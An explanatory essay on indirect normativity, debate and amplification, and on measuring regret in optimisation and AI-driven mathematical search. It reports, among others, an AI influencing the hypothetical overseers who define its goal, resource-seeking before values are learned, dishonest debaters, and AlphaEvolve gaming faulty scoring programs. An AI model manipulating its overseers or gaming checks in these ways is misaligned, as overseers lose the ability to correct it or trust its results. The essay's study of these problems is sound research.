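Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, leaves the content of an AI's values open. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying those values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. A good outcome is then whatever people would endorse after reflecting with all the time, information and help they could use, and the agent acts on its best estimate of what that would be. Nobody will carry out this reflection, so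 the agent's results will never be checked against it.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, states the idea for one person:

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge the world } w \text{ to be after idealised reflection.}$$

To maximise the expected value of $U$, an agent also needs probabilities for the possible worlds and a rule for working out what would follow from each action. Decision theorists disagree about how to supply these. The essay therefore suggests scoring actions instead. It defines $U'(a)$ as how good a person would judge action $a$ to be after idealised reflection, which would also cover the disputed questions. The person needs to understand the consequences of actions only as well as the AI does, because consequences the AI can't foresee don't affect its choice.

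An agent can behave sensibly without knowing the verdict. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that draining a marsh for farmland would be judged good on reflection (a score of 1) and a 10% chance that it would be judged a disaster (a score of −20). Leaving the marsh alone would score 0.5 either way. Draining has an expected score of −1.1, so the agent leaves the marsh alone.

The best-known earlier proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. Under this proposal, the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It should act on these extrapolated wishes only where they agree. Yudkowsky's description is in prose and leaves open what counts as agreement. For example, it doesn't determine what the AI should do if nine people in ten would come to want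 something and the tenth would come to dread it.

### A person, a computer and a number

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, replaced humanity with one person and tried to make every part of the definition mathematical:

1. Record one person's brain in detail. Define $H$ as the model that a brute-force search would select as the best explanation of the recordings. Given any input, $H$ returns what the person would do.
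2. Define $T$, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time. Nobody has to build $T$, so a mathematical definition is enough.
3. Connect $H$ to $T$, so that $H$ can write any program, run it and read the result. $H$ might use this to make a pleasant place to think, copy itself for company, or simulate other people and whole societies.
4. When $H$ has finished, it returns a number, which is the value of $U$.
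5. Give an AI the goal of making $U$ as high as possible. The AI never has to run the process, only to reason about what it would return.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but infeasible to count. The comparison is more favourable to the proposal than it may seem, because mathematicians can use the prime number theorem to estimate that number to about thirty significant digits. They could not do this without the theorem, and nobody has a comparable theorem about people who think for centuries.

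Christiano claimed only that the definition was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

Even the first step can go wrong. Christiano (2011) pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest specification of a person's behaviour may consist essentially of that description. A search for a simple $H$ would then return a model of the whole universe without isolating the person. It is not obvious how to connect such a model to a computer that the universe doesn't contain.

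Christiano and early readers discussed problems with the later steps under *Formalizing value extrapolation*. Someone locked up for life with a moral question might become mentally ill or answer out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power lets $H$ create a comfortable environment and a community. But $H$ would then have to design, alone, a society that stays productive and keeps its values for as long as the work takes, which one reader thought far too hard. $H$ might also hang the computer by accident. Stopping every program after a million years would prevent this, but Christiano wanted $H$ to eventually be able to run programs of any length, and no general method can distinguish very long programs from endless ones.

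The modeller's choices also affect the verdict. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. The paper's author is less charitable and less clear-headed when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of $H$, but empathy rests partly on the capacity to suffer, which is a reason to keep it in. Deciding whether to include hunger is therefore a moral choice, although it looks like an engineering one.

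Christiano's main defence was that an AI doesn't need the exact value of $U$. We can tell that the process would condemn torture, so an AI that reasons as well as we do can tell too. A reader responded with a variation in which the AI gets only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and $H$ is defined by a search for recordings that match it. The definition still picks out the same person, but the AI can't derive anything about that person from it. Christiano answered that the AI could learn by watching or questioning the people around it. The reader doubted that it could ask useful questions when nobody can formally define "torture". That doubt now looks weak, because language models predict people's reactions to torture without any such definition. The hash example still shows that a perfectly precise definition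 can give an agent no information it can use to choose its actions.

### An agent that influences its own definition

In the 2012 version, $U$ is a single number, so it can guide the AI only if the people inside the process work out what the AI does, perhaps by simulating it, and set the number accordingly. One reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* argued that if the hypothetical people's answer depends on a prediction of the AI's behaviour, the AI can affect the answer by choosing how to behave, even though no signal passes between them. It might then behave in whatever way leads them to return a goal that is easy to achieve. The reader thought this was a strong argument against any kind of indirect normativity.

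One answer was to keep the AI out of the process, which would take no input, would not simulate the AI, and would return its result blindly. The people inside would need a similar precaution anyway, since they shouldn't run any other dangerous AI in their simulations either. The process could then no longer return a single number, because a number that didn't depend on the AI's conduct would give the AI nothing to work toward. It would have to return a rule for scoring outcomes instead.

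The other answer was that the people inside should let the AI in once they know how to do so safely, because this is how they control it. Christiano added that they could watch the AI's reasoning about them while deciding on its score. This answer keeps the single number but relies on the people to recognise manipulation. They would have unlimited time and computing power, which no real overseer has. The answer is therefore stronger for the hypothetical process than for any supervised AI that engineers could build.

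A more practical worry is that an AI that still knows little about $U$ may first gather resources, which help with almost any goal, and do great damage before it learns that the damage is bad according to $U$. Christiano's readers called such a system "eventually friendly". It would satisfy the definition in the long run but would not protect people alive before then.

### Delegation one step at a time

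*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is mainly about getting an AI to tell people what it knows, for example that someone has tampered with a camera whose pictures look fine. It also sketches a new version of indirect normativity:

1. A person today considers people who might exist a little later, in futures that the AI could bring about, and picks the ones they would most trust to judge. These will often be later versions of themselves, provided the AI has kept them safe.
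2. The chosen people pick delegates in the same way, and so on many times.
3. Delegates far along the chain understand enough to evaluate consequences that the first person could not.
4. The AI predicts these choices and aims for futures that the later delegates would approve.

Christiano later explained the change. The 2012 definition depended on a vast abstract computation that an AI might be unable to reason about even after becoming powerful. It also depended on people in a very strange situation, who might reach conclusions that ordinary people would reject. The new version needs only predictions about fairly ordinary people and the near future, which any AI capable of gaining power should be good at making. Researchers might also realistically get an AI to report these predictions honestly.

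Someone objected that the chain could lead to people in very improbable futures, whom the AI has no need to understand. Christiano replied that the delegates should be as similar as possible to the people who will actually exist, ideally indistinguishable from them. Another difficulty is that a later delegate who realises that something went wrong early on has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different future in which that delegate never exists. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this, but thought many other ways of defining values had the problem in a worse form.

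Small risks also add up over many handovers, as they do over the patrol robot's nights. If each handover has an independent 1% chance of an unnoticed mistake, a chain of 52 handovers has only about a 59% chance of containing none.

### Two orders of reflection

All of these proposals assume that reflection eventually settles, that the endpoint doesn't depend on the route, that it has authority over the person who started, and that an agent can estimate it. One example, which extends a case from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, can test each assumption. Carlsmith is drawn to the view that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for that person, but he has described many difficulties with it.

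Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Suppose that Ines, an altruist, will read it during her reflection and will also spend a year caring for dying patients, an experience that makes people's concern for others just as firm as the novel makes their egoism. If she reads the novel first, she becomes an egoist and the year of caring doesn't move her. If she starts with the patients, she remains an altruist and finds the novel shallow. She ends up with the same facts and the same two experiences either way, so her final values depend on which came first.

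Ines's reflection converges in both orders, but on different values, so convergence doesn't guarantee a single answer. Reflection may also fail to converge. If each experience undid the other's effect and Ines kept returning to both, her values would change back and forth forever, and there would be no endpoint for an agent to estimate. A designer could stop her after a thousand years, but the result might differ from the result after a thousand and one. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* criticises the 2012 proposal for replacing the question of right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation. It also acknowledges that a simulated person's views might stabilise in the long run, in which case the stopping time would matter less.

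When the two orders give different answers, the 2012 definition still returns one number, because $H$ will choose one order or the other. The choice might depend on Ines's mood when the engineers scanned her brain. The definition would be exact, but its result would hardly represent her better than the opposite result. Carlsmith suspects that much real deliberation is similarly sensitive to the weather, breakfast and which book someone read first. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* says that social surroundings also shape people's moral views, through the status games they are playing, and may lead them to want those views fixed so that further reflection can't change them.

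The agent can assign probabilities to the two endpoints, but their meaning depends on whether there is a fact about where Ines's reflection leads. Suppose a project scores 1 by the altruist's values and 0 by the egoist's, and an alternative scores 0.6 by both. The project is better if the altruist endpoint has a weight above 60%. If there is a fact about where her reflection leads, the weight reflects ignorance, and research could change it. If instead the endpoint depends on the order, with 70% of the possible orders leading to altruism and 30% to egoism, research won't change the weight, and someone has to decide whether counting orders is a fair way to choose. Carlsmith's response is partly to tolerate the indeterminacy. Hardly any of a person's plausible idealised selves would devote everything to making helium or eating bricks, so these would be mistakes even if the selves disagree about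 much else.

Now suppose that every order leads to egoism, because anyone who reflects will read the novel early on. Ines's reflection then converges regardless of the order, but she can still wonder beforehand whether the novel would enlighten or corrupt her. Knowing that she would approve of the change afterwards doesn't help, since she would approve in either case. For a factual question, we can distinguish teaching from brainwashing by asking whether the resulting belief is true. We can't use that test here, because on the view in question the outcome of her reflection determines what is valuable for her.

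Ines might rely on the way she now prefers to reflect. But she may be torn about that too, and relying on it would exempt her present preferences about method from criticism while leaving all her other values open to it. She could instead use the method she would choose after ideal reflection, but this is circular, because each version of Ines in the original example would recommend the order that produced her. Carlsmith concludes that self-approval is too easy to obtain to confer authority.

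He also finds no natural place to stop idealising. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would give a good verdict, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years might correct their mistakes, and further copies could check every step. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number. The robot whose button is always worth more later had the same difficulty, but its payoffs approached a known ceiling, while better and better processes may not approach any limit.

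Carlsmith responds by treating idealised selves as advisers. A person who learns that reflection would turn them into a villain can refuse to become one, and in his view they partly create their values by making this choice, rather than discovering them. A designer who picks the process of reflection is therefore already making a choice about values, and somebody has to take responsibility for it.

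Christiano largely agrees that idealised judgement fails as a definition of goodness, but he defends it as a heuristic for people who are too busy fending off catastrophe to work out what is good. They can hand the question to versions of themselves who are safer and have more time, in small steps, with each version approving the next. He grants that even the simplest of these steps involves value judgements. Ines could hand over to a rested version of herself who has neither read the novel nor begun the year of care. That version would still have to choose the order, though she would be better placed to do so.

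Ines could lose something that matters to her now if she bets that reflection converges and hers happens to start with the novel. Some people think one should make the bet anyway, because those who defer to reflection gain if it converges and lose nothing if it doesn't, since no answer is then better than another. This may be right for someone whose values are still largely unformed, but Ines already cares about other people.

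The example also shows a limit on what an agent can estimate. If the order depends on the weather, an agent might predict Ines's behaviour for the next year almost perfectly and still have no better than an even chance of predicting her final values. More data about her character won't improve those odds, but they may be accurate, and the agent can use them to look for actions that both versions of her would accept.

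### Amplification and debate

Amplification and debate are meant to approximate the result of long reflection using steps short enough for a person to judge. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described amplification in 2018. A person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of an AI assistant, each answering a smaller question. The designers train a new assistant to give the same answers as this team, then give the person copies of the new assistant and repeat. If every round of training works, the assistant comes to imitate an enormous tree of people who consult other people, although each person only splits up one question and combines the answers.

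In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the same year, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose a question breaks into ten parts, each part into ten more, and so on for six levels. There are a million questions at the bottom, too many to check, but the debaters follow only one branch. At each level, one defends the current answer and the other names the part it considers wrong, so the judge has to settle only the last small question. This works if every false answer has a false part and the opponent can always find it.

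A judge with limited computing power who reads one written argument can check answers to problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. The 2018 theorem shows that if the same judge watches a debate between optimal players, the correct answer wins for every problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a far larger class. Optimal play may require more computation from the honest debater than any real system could do. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation even if its opponent uses vastly more. Theorems of this kind also assume that the judge answers the final small question correctly, and they don't establish whether training will produce debaters who use the winning strategies.

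Debate can also fail when neither side can find the flaw in an argument. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into a hundred plausible parts, at least one of which must be false, but neither side can tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong and still loses, because it has to name the false part. In prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), it no longer has to. One AI, the prover, divides the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability, and the prover then has to pick a part and argue that its probability is too high or too low. An estimator that can't find the flaw can give every part 99%. If the prover can't find the flaw either, it has no good way to argue against any of these probabilities, so hiding the flaw is no longer a winning strategy.

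Under the theorem, an honest prover can win without much more computation than its opponent, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A proof that needs all of a hundred independent steps isn't stable, because estimates of 99% for each step give only about 37% for the whole. An honest prover needs an argument that tolerates small errors, such as one with several separate lines of support, and an AI could not find such an argument for every true claim.

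The experimental evidence is encouraging mainly where the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, against 60% without a debate. In a 2025 study of weaker systems overseeing stronger ones, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game when the overseen system was 400 points stronger on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. In their three other games, the rate was below 14%. Also in 2025, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues worked out that a safety argument based on debate would need to show that good play implies honesty, that the system would stay honest after release, and that its users could tolerate some mistakes.

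The questions in these experiments have correct answers, as do the problems in the theorems. The question of what Ines would value after reflection may not have one. If she is the judge and the debaters take turns showing her arguments that permanently change her, the side that goes first may win even if neither side says anything false. Amplification has the same problem when the person at the top of the tree decides which question to ask first. So both methods can help an agent with the factual parts of an ideal judgement, such as what a policy would do, but they don't help it choose between two endpoints of reflection that are both fully informed.

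### Evidence that an estimate is improving

Nobody can compare an estimate of the ideal verdict with the verdict itself, but people can carry out the beginning of the reflection. An agent could predict what a thousand people will think about a policy after a month of reading and discussion, and researchers could then hold that month of discussion and compare the results with the prediction. If the agent also correctly predicts which people will change their minds and which arguments will move them, it has learned something about reflection that it could not have learned from a survey of present opinions. The test is limited, as any finite record is, because a month-long trial won't show a change of view that typically comes after fifty years of thought, however many people take part.

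Researchers can test path dependence more directly by giving groups of people the same material in different, randomly chosen orders. If the groups reach very different judgements, the researchers have found path dependence over that period, and an agent that confidently predicts a single verdict is probably wrong. Similar judgements would somewhat strengthen the case for convergence, though a later book or experience could still lead the groups to disagree. It would help to test the same people again years later, and to include arguments that the designers find unwelcome.

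For the factual parts, researchers can test debate on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, as in the experiments with stories. If debate brings judges closer to those answers, and keeps doing so as the debaters become more capable, that is a reason to trust it on similar questions without known answers.

If the agent's estimate has stopped changing, that is only weak evidence that it matches the ideal judgement, since a method can settle on a wrong answer, or on a right one without any sign that it has done so. Agreement among several AI systems adds little if they all learned from the same writing. If people approve of the estimate after the agent explains it, their approval is ambiguous, because the explanation may have changed their values instead of predicting where those values would lead. Researchers can reduce that ambiguity by recording the agent's prediction before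 anyone sees it and comparing it with the conclusions of people who never talk to the agent.

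## Measuring progress toward a maximum whose value is unknown

A program that searches for dense sphere packings can score every packing it finds, but nobody knows how far its best score is below the maximum. Many ordinary searches are like this. For example, an engineer tuning a machine-learning model can measure each result without knowing the best possible result.

### What the agent's own results leave out

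An agent's **regret** is the best achievable score minus the score it achieved:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = V^* - V^\pi .$$

Regret is a standard term in the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the amount by which an algorithm's total reward falls short of that of an oracle that always plays the arm with the highest average payout. Suppose an algorithm earns 550 over 1,000 plays. Its regret is 50 if the best arm pays 0.6 on average and 350 if the best arm pays 0.9. If the algorithm tried that arm only twice, we can't tell from its log which of these is true.

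An agent can reduce its regret without knowing how large that regret is. Regret is the maximum score $V^*$ minus the agent's score, so raising the expected score lowers the expected regret by the same amount. An engineer can therefore measure the reduction without knowing $V^*$: if a program's score rises from 4 to 9, its regret falls by 5. But the engineer cannot tell whether it fell from 6 to 1 or from 1,000 to 995.

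To find out how much regret remains, one needs outside information about the maximum. If anyone has ever achieved a score of $b$, the maximum is at least $b$. If someone has proved that no score exceeds $u$, it is at most $u$. For an agent that scores $s$, this gives

$$b - s \;\le\; \text{Regret} \;\le\; u - s .$$

A new record raises the lower end of this range, and a better proof lowers the upper end. An agent that holds the record has $b = s$, so the lower end is zero and it can learn more only from a proof.

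### Certificates

A certificate is a checkable proof that the unknown maximum lies no higher than a stated value. A small problem shows how one works. Choose $x$ and $y$ to maximise $3x + 2y$, subject to

$$x + y \le 4, \qquad x \le 2, \qquad x, y \ge 0 .$$

The candidate $(1, 3)$ satisfies every constraint and scores $3 + 6 = 9$. To see how good that is, multiply the first constraint by 3, which gives $3x + 3y \le 12$. Since $y$ is not negative,

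$$3x + 2y \;\le\; 3x + 3y \;\le\; 12 .$$

This holds for every permitted choice of $x$ and $y$, so the candidate is at most 3 below the maximum. A better proof doubles the first constraint and adds the second:

$$3x + 2y \;=\; 2(x + y) + x \;\le\; 8 + 2 \;=\; 10 .$$

We now know that the candidate is at most 1 below the maximum, although the candidate and its regret haven't changed. In this problem we can also find the maximum exactly, because $(2, 2)$ scores exactly 10. The maximum is therefore 10, and the candidate's regret is 1.

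Both proofs use the same method. Multiplying $x + y \le 4$ by some $p \ge 0$ and $x \le 2$ by some $q \ge 0$, then adding the results, gives $(p+q)x + py \le 4p + 2q$. If $p + q \ge 3$ and $p \ge 2$, the left side is at least $3x + 2y$, so $4p + 2q$ is a ceiling on the score. Setting $p = 3, q = 0$ gives a ceiling of 12, and $p = 2, q = 1$ gives 10. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest ceiling is itself an optimisation problem, called the dual. Someone who distrusts the program that found the multipliers can check them with a few lines of arithmetic.

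For linear problems like this one, if there is a maximum, some choice of multipliers gives a ceiling equal to it. Other problems can leave a gap between the two. If $x$ and $y$ must be whole numbers with $2x + 2y \le 3$, the largest possible $x + y$ is 1, but halving the constraint gives a ceiling of 1.5. Rounding down closes this gap, but it won't close every gap in larger problems.

Sphere packing has certificates too. A method by Cohn and Elkies, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes, uses a function $f$ on $n$-dimensional space. The function must be zero or negative at every distance of $r$ or more from the centre, and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves, must never be negative. Any such function proves that the density of every packing is at most

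$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(n/2+1)}\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)^{n}\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)},$$

which is the volume of a ball of radius $r/2$ multiplied by $f(0)/\hat f(0)$. In one dimension, a triangular bump of height 1 that reaches zero at distance 1 gives a ceiling of exactly 1. That is correct, because intervals laid end to end fill a line. The best possible $f$ also gives the true maximum in dimensions 8 and 24, and Cohn and Elkies conjectured that it does in dimension 2. Mathematicians don't expect it to in the remaining dimensions, so there even a perfect search for $f$ would probably leave a gap.

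### Records and ceilings in AI-driven mathematics

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* applies AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, most of which involve finding the largest or smallest value of some quantity. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, a program written by the user runs and scores the new versions, and those with high scores become the basis for the next round.

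For most of the problems, each evolving program is a search method rather than a direct construction of a mathematical object. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it produces. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates that takes little compute. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and beat them on several. The team also reported the problems where it fell short.

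Any object that such a search finds is an example, so it bounds the answer on one side only, as with the kissing number in five dimensions. In eleven dimensions, an arrangement of 593 balls shows that 593 is possible, but not that 594 is impossible. These were the best known bounds on kissing numbers in late 2025, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*:

| Dimension | Best arrangement found | Proven ceiling | Record as a share of the ceiling |
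|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| 5 | 40 | 44 | 91% |
| 6 | 72 | 77 | 94% |
| 7 | 126 | 134 | 94% |
| 8 | 240 | 240 | 100% |
| 9 | 306 | 363 | 84% |
| 10 | 510 | 553 | 92% |
| 11 | 593 | 868 | 68% |

AlphaEvolve raised the record in dimension 11 from 592 balls to 593. That progress is measurable, but the remaining distance to the maximum is known only to be between 0 and 275 balls, compared with between 0 and 276 before. The record is 68% of the proven upper bound, which may reflect the weakness of the known proofs more than the quality of the arrangement, since the true maximum could be 593. In dimension 4, Musin closed the gap by lowering the upper bound with a modified linear programming bound, which is related to the dual proofs in the small problem.

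Search can help find upper bounds when a program can build and check the certificate. AlphaEvolve searched for Cohn and Elkies's functions $f$, using a scoring program with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Its results matched Cohn and Elkies's figures to four digits in low dimensions and improved on them in higher ones, but set no new records for sphere packing upper bounds.

The rate at which a record improves can be a poor guide to its distance from the maximum. In one of the 67 problems, a short classical argument shows that a certain ratio cannot exceed 1, and the record stood at 0.88922. A quick AlphaEvolve run raised it to 0.8962, and then Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. These gains were about 0.007 and 0.005, so an observer might have concluded that the record was levelling off near 0.91, although the bound of 1 left room for a much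 larger gain. The team then ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours. It also found gradient-based methods, combined them with other tricks, and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. The team believes that more steps would raise the record further.

Researchers can measure a search method's regret directly by testing it on a solved problem. The best constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is $(11+\sqrt{61})/12$, or about 1.5675. Mathematicians had conjectured 1.5 until Aldaz found a better example. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 on its own and about 1.533 with hints based on Aldaz's work, so its regret was about 0.06 without the hints and 0.03 with them. However, on several other solved inequalities it produced the best function almost at once, and the team thinks the language model recognised them. Results on famous solved problems may therefore make a method look closer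 to the maximum than it would be on an open problem.

Telling AlphaEvolve what was achievable also changed its search. The team asked it for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane with $q^2$ points. In such a set, every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. For certain values of $q$, mathematicians knew sets that leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, but AlphaEvolve's sets left out far fewer, on the order of $q \log q$. The team then told AlphaEvolve that the smaller size was possible, without saying how to reach it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and eventually matched the known size. Nobody could have given this hint for an open problem, because the achievable size would have been unknown.

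### When a record comes from a faulty scoring program

The inequality $b \le V^*$ holds only if somebody really achieved $b$. The AlphaEvolve team's first problem was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the overlaps numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and received an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved a ceiling of 0.411, so any higher score has to be an error. Such a certificate can reveal a faulty scoring program as well as bound regret, but it can't reveal a false score below the ceiling.

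The team saw such cheating elsewhere, for instance when the scoring program checked a condition at only finitely many points, though it had to hold everywhere. They would now restrict the search in the overlap problem to step functions with fixed step sizes, which leave less room for irregularities.

Careful design can remove some loopholes in advance. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives the example of packing equal circles into a square. The searching program supplies only the centres of the circles, and the scoring program works out the largest radius that fits:

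$$r = \min\Big(\min_i\{x_i,\,1-x_i,\,y_i,\,1-y_i\},\ \tfrac12\min_{i<j}\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\Big).$$

A program can't gain by reporting a radius that makes the circles overlap, because it never reports a radius. Bérczi's main experiments, on three harder problems, still needed about ten runs each, partly to close loopholes between runs.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 113 problems, 103 of them unsolved. Where the optimum is unknown, an answer passes if it beats the best published result. In one problem, the system must find seven rows of six increasing whole numbers, with each row starting from 0 and no difference between two numbers in the same row occurring twice anywhere. The goal is to make the largest number as small as possible. The best published result is 112, so the largest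 number in a passing answer must be 111 or less. A pass would prove that 112 was not optimal. If 112 is optimal, every system will fail, and nobody will be able to tell from those failures whether a better answer is impossible or just hard to find.

The best system the researchers tested, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 of the 113 problems, including six that were previously unsolved. Another 16 of its answers passed the numerical check but used forbidden operations, such as computing an integral numerically when the problem asked for a formula. With the numerical check alone, its count would have more than doubled. The researchers use a language model to detect forbidden operations and say that it, too, can make mistakes.

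### Searching for the single best result

Without a certificate, random sampling can still provide some assurance. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2016) state a "rule of 59" in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*. The best of 59 independent random samples has at least a 95% chance of being in the top 5% of the distribution, because the chance that all 59 miss the top 5% is $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. The rule needs almost no assumptions, but it concerns rank rather than value, and the top 5% may contain one result a thousand times better than the rest. It also does not show whether another way of drawing samples would be better.

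In the extreme bandit problem, an agent chooses between ways of drawing samples, called arms, and only the best result counts. Suppose arm A always yields 50, while arm B yields 1,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A has the higher average, 50 against 10. But over 100 pulls the expected largest result is 50 for A and about 634 for B, so a chemist screening compounds for a single drug should prefer a method like B.

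In an ordinary bandit problem, the arm with the highest average is best however long the game lasts. Here the best arm depends on the number of pulls. After five pulls, B's expected largest payout is 49, so A is slightly better. After six, it is 58.5, so B is better. Even with five pulls, playing A once and B four times is better than playing either arm alone, with an expected largest payout of about 87. Nishihara and colleagues nonetheless compare policies with the best single arm for a given number of pulls, because a policy that can't match that arm can't match the best possible plan either.

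Extreme regret can be measured by time. If the best single arm reaches some expected result in $T$ pulls and the policy needs $T'$ pulls to match it, the policy's extreme regret is $T'/T$. The difference in scores would be misleading when rewards have an upper limit, because any policy that keeps trying every arm eventually gets close to that limit, and the difference shrinks to zero no matter how much time the policy wastes.

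A policy would match the best arm asymptotically if this ratio settled at 1 or below. Nishihara and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee this. For every policy there are $K$ arms for which

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{T'}{T} \;\ge\; K .$$

With ten arms, for example, any policy will face arbitrarily long searches in which it needs about ten times as many pulls as someone who knew the best arm. Taking turns among the arms never needs more than that, because it gives each arm a tenth of the pulls. So in the worst case, no policy has a better long-run guarantee than taking turns.

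The proof uses an endless series of prizes, each better and rarer than the one before, and assigns each to an arm at random. Finding one prize reveals nothing about which arm holds the next, so the policy has to search all the arms again while the oracle goes straight to the right one. The prizes have to become rare extremely fast. With two arms, the chance per pull is 1 in 16 for the first prize, 1 in 65,536 for the second and about 1 in $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the third. No real search would last long enough to find the third, but past results alone still can't rule such arms out.

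To get a guarantee, one has to assume something about the tails of the arms' distributions, meaning how the probability of very large rewards falls off:

- In *Extreme bandits*, which appeared in 2014 and was posted again as a preprint in 2026, Carpentier and Valko assume that the chance of a reward above $x$ falls roughly like $Cx^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$. Their algorithm estimates $C$ and $\alpha$ for each arm, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and plays the arm with the highest estimated maximum. The gap to the best arm then becomes negligible as a fraction of the best arm's expected maximum.
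- Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, mainly need one arm to dominate. Beyond some level, it must always be more likely than any other arm to exceed a given reward, by at least a fixed factor above 1. With a mild further condition on that arm, the gap itself shrinks to zero.
- Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, assume that rewards have an upper limit and often come close to it. Pulls of inferior arms then make up a shrinking share of the total.

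Baudry and colleagues also advise against comparing only the largest reward seen from each arm, because a single freak result can make the wrong arm look best, and this risk falls slowly as data accumulates. Instead, they divide each arm's results into batches, take the largest result in each batch, and compare, say, the medians of these maxima. A freak result then affects only one batch. With large enough batches, the chance of choosing the wrong arm falls exponentially with the number of batches.

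Rezaei Balef and colleagues designed their method for choosing among types of machine-learning model, where each pull tries one more setting of the chosen type. They examined results from four sets of benchmarks and found that most settings score close to the best their model type can achieve. They conclude that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their problem, because it relies on high rewards that are far rarer than those in the benchmarks. This seems right for tuning models. Assuming the same of a mathematical search would be riskier, because a change of method can produce a late jump like the one from 0.90 to 0.961.

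All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about rewards larger than any yet observed. Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, for instance, requires as input the speed at which each tail approaches the form $Cx^{-\alpha}$, or at least a lower bound on that speed. They cite a proof that no general test can determine the speed from data. The searcher must therefore get this information from another source, much as the owner of the patrol robot had to know the smallest possible chance of a breakdown.

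### Estimating regret to choose training tasks

In regret-based environment design, an adversary (a second program) picks the training levels on which the agent's regret is highest. If it picked the levels with the lowest scores instead, it would choose mazes in which the goal is walled off, where the agent has nothing to learn. Regret in those mazes is zero because no policy does any better.

The adversary needs to know the best achievable score on each level, and usually nobody does. One substitute is the score of another agent trained on the same levels, an approach that goes back to Dennis and colleagues (2020). Another is the best return so far:

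$$\hat G(\pi;\theta) = \hat V_{\max}(\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\hat V_{\max}(\theta)$ is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on level $\theta$ and $\hat V_{\text{latest}}$ is the current policy's average there.

Both substitutes use the highest observed return in place of the maximum, so they tend to underestimate regret. If the agent has never reached the goal on some level, its best and current returns are both zero and so is its estimated regret, even if a good policy would succeed every time. A second agent helps only if it succeeds where the first one fails. If both fail for the same reason, the estimate is again zero. The estimates can also be too high in levels that involve chance, because a single lucky run may earn more than any policy could on average.

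### Minimax regret against goal misgeneralisation

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tests whether this kind of training prevents an agent from learning the wrong goal, as happened with Shah and colleagues' shield-gathering agent. In the main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner therefore gets almost as much reward as one that has learned to find cheese. After training, when the cheese can be anywhere, the first mouse still runs competently to the corner even if the cheese is elsewhere.

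Ordinary training maximises the average score over the training levels. Suppose a mouse is trained to reach cheese, the cheese is in the corner in all but 1% of levels, and each level is worth at most 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training method that stops within 0.01 of the best average may settle on that behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if levels that separate the two goals make up no more of the training than the method's margin of error, some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal perfectly. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it will.

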